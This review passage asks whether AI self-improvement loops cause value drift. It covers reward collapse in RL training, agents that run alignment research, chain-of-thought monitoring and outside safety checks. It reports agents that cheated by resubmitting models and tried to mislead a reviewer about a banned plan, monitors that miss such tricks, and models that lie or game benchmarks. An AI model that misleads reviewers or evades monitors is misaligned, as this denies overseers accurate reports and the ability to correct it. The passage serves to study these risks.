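*Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (Lin, 2026) provides a control case because the judge was a program that never changed. The program gave Qwen2.5-7B a reward of 1 for solving a competitive-programming problem and 0 otherwise. The share of problems the model solved on its first attempt rose from 25% to 81% in 50 steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200.

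That was a single run. Lin then trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in chains of ten 20-step stages, with several random seeds, and the rise and fall recurred. Switching from a simpler policy-gradient method to GRPO raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average score at the end of the chain from 11.8% to 20.7%. Within each stage, its score still fell about 17 points from its peak by the end. Penalties for moving too far from earlier weights didn't prevent the collapse either.

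Lin attributes the collapse to the model narrowing its behaviour around brittle patterns that had earned rewards, and losing its broader ability to write code. Whatever the exact mechanism, it happened without a changing judge, so a collapse during self-improvement doesn't prove that a changing judge caused it.

The shape of the training curves gives some clue to why a run failed. In Lin's runs, the quantity the grader rewarded collapsed, which suggests unstable training. In Shafayat and colleagues' runs, the reward jumped instead, and only the comparison with fixed labels showed that the changing judge was the cause. Neither Shao and colleagues' Absolute Zero nor Han and colleagues' experiments isolate the effect of a changing judge in this way.

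### How far models already train other models

Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme have given models much of the work of safety training. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) describe an agent that reduces safety failures in other models with minimal human intervention. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that agents outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision.

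The most detailed account is by Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents searched for training methods to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy, in models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each benchmark, the agents' score depended on

(score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

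The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of these fractions over several benchmarks. If they failed to improve on even one benchmark, their score was zero, so they couldn't trade one kind of safety for another. For all ten problems, the best method also improved behaviour on a benchmark that the agents never knew about.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65% on Petri, an automated behaviour audit. The released Opus 4.8, which had all of Anthropic's alignment training, scored 72%.

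This is the closest example here to an AI system improving its successor's values, and the change was in the right direction. However, Sonnet 5 was optimising the Petri score itself, so the 65% is the best of many attempts at a known target. The early version had also already received some alignment training. The experiment covered only one generation, and the researchers didn't test whether the gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is an important gap given what happened to the Absolute Zero models.

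The main experiments show how losses could build up undetected over more generations. The agents' methods lowered the models' scores for following instructions on all ten problems, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. These methods passed the check for lost abilities because it could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. If each generation lost 10 points and developers compared it only with the one before, a score of 80% could fall to 30% in five generations without failing the check. A comparison with the original model would detect the decline by the second generation.

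The agents also cheated occasionally. A monitor flagged 39 of their 1,601 methods. In 26 cases, an agent had resubmitted the same model, hoping to score higher by chance, and in eight, it had tried to mislead the reviewer about a banned plan. None of the methods reported as best involved cheating. But the monitor was Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, so it may have missed tricks that an unrelated judge or a person would catch. Chen, Wen and Kirchner note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

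These are research projects, so they don't show how much of a released model's training Anthropic leaves to other models.

### Checks outside the loop

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines include having both AI agents and people clean the training data, and having graders penalise attempts to exploit the training environment.

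Under the guidelines, automated graders also should not see a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. This cuts off an input loop, so training can't directly reward a model for reasoning that looks harmless. Monitors that do read the reasoning then have a better chance of finding out what the model is doing.

Developers haven't always followed this rule. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* reports that graders saw recent OpenAI models' reasoning during some of the training. OpenAI presented evidence that this hadn't made the models harder to monitor, and Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed with the analysis.

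Monitoring may still become harder for other reasons. An OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026), found that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can both increase a model's control over what it writes in its reasoning. The study used this control as an imperfect proxy for how hard a model is to monitor. It didn't measure values, but its findings bear on whether an overseer would notice them changing.

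People outside the training process provide another check. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves to each new stage, with possible oversight by a board committee. The company held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. In November 2026, it signed agreements with four outside assessors. One, Apollo Research, will examine whether training gave models an incentive to work against their developers. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that they lack the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

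None of the small loops in the earlier sections had comparable protection, which is a good reason not to apply their failure rates to real developers. But people can review only a limited amount of what agents do. In June 2026, Help Net Security reported that people at Anthropic reviewed roughly 30 summaries of internal agents' work a week. If those were a random sample, reviewers would need ten weeks to have a 95% chance of finding a fault present in 1% of sessions. Anthropic filters the sessions first, so the real odds should be better, provided the filter can detect the fault. Help Net Security also reported that a monitor can lag behind a new model, because it keeps applying rules written for the old one until somebody updates them.

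### Evidence that would change the picture

The most informative experiment would train two chains of models from the same starting point. In one, each generation would help to train and grade the next. In the other, the training would be the same but the grades would come from a fixed outside source. The effect of the loop would then be

(fall in safety with self-grading) − (fall in safety with outside grading)

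If safety fell from 95% to 80% in the first chain and from 95% to 83% in the second, the loop would account for only 3 of the 15 points. A larger difference between the chains that grew with each generation and appeared in repeated runs would greatly strengthen the inference. So would human audits that found faults in later generations that every model overseer had missed.

The case that self-improvement causes value drift would be weaker if safety held steady over many generations, even with heavy training on other tasks between audits. It would also be weaker if safety fell just as much when people wrote the tasks and supplied the grades, which would point to ordinary forgetting, or if a small amount of outside safety data stopped the decline, as a few true answers did in Rentschler and Roberts' training.

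Public tests don't yet provide this evidence. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* (2026) reports cheating rates from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok on a benchmark called CheatBench. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* (2026) reports rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash on a different test by the security company Gray Swan. These figures compare developers at one moment. Repeating the same test on successive models from one company would be more useful, especially if the company disclosed how much of each model's training and grading its predecessor had done. Even then, a falling rate wouldn't be good news if the newer models were simply better at recognising a test.
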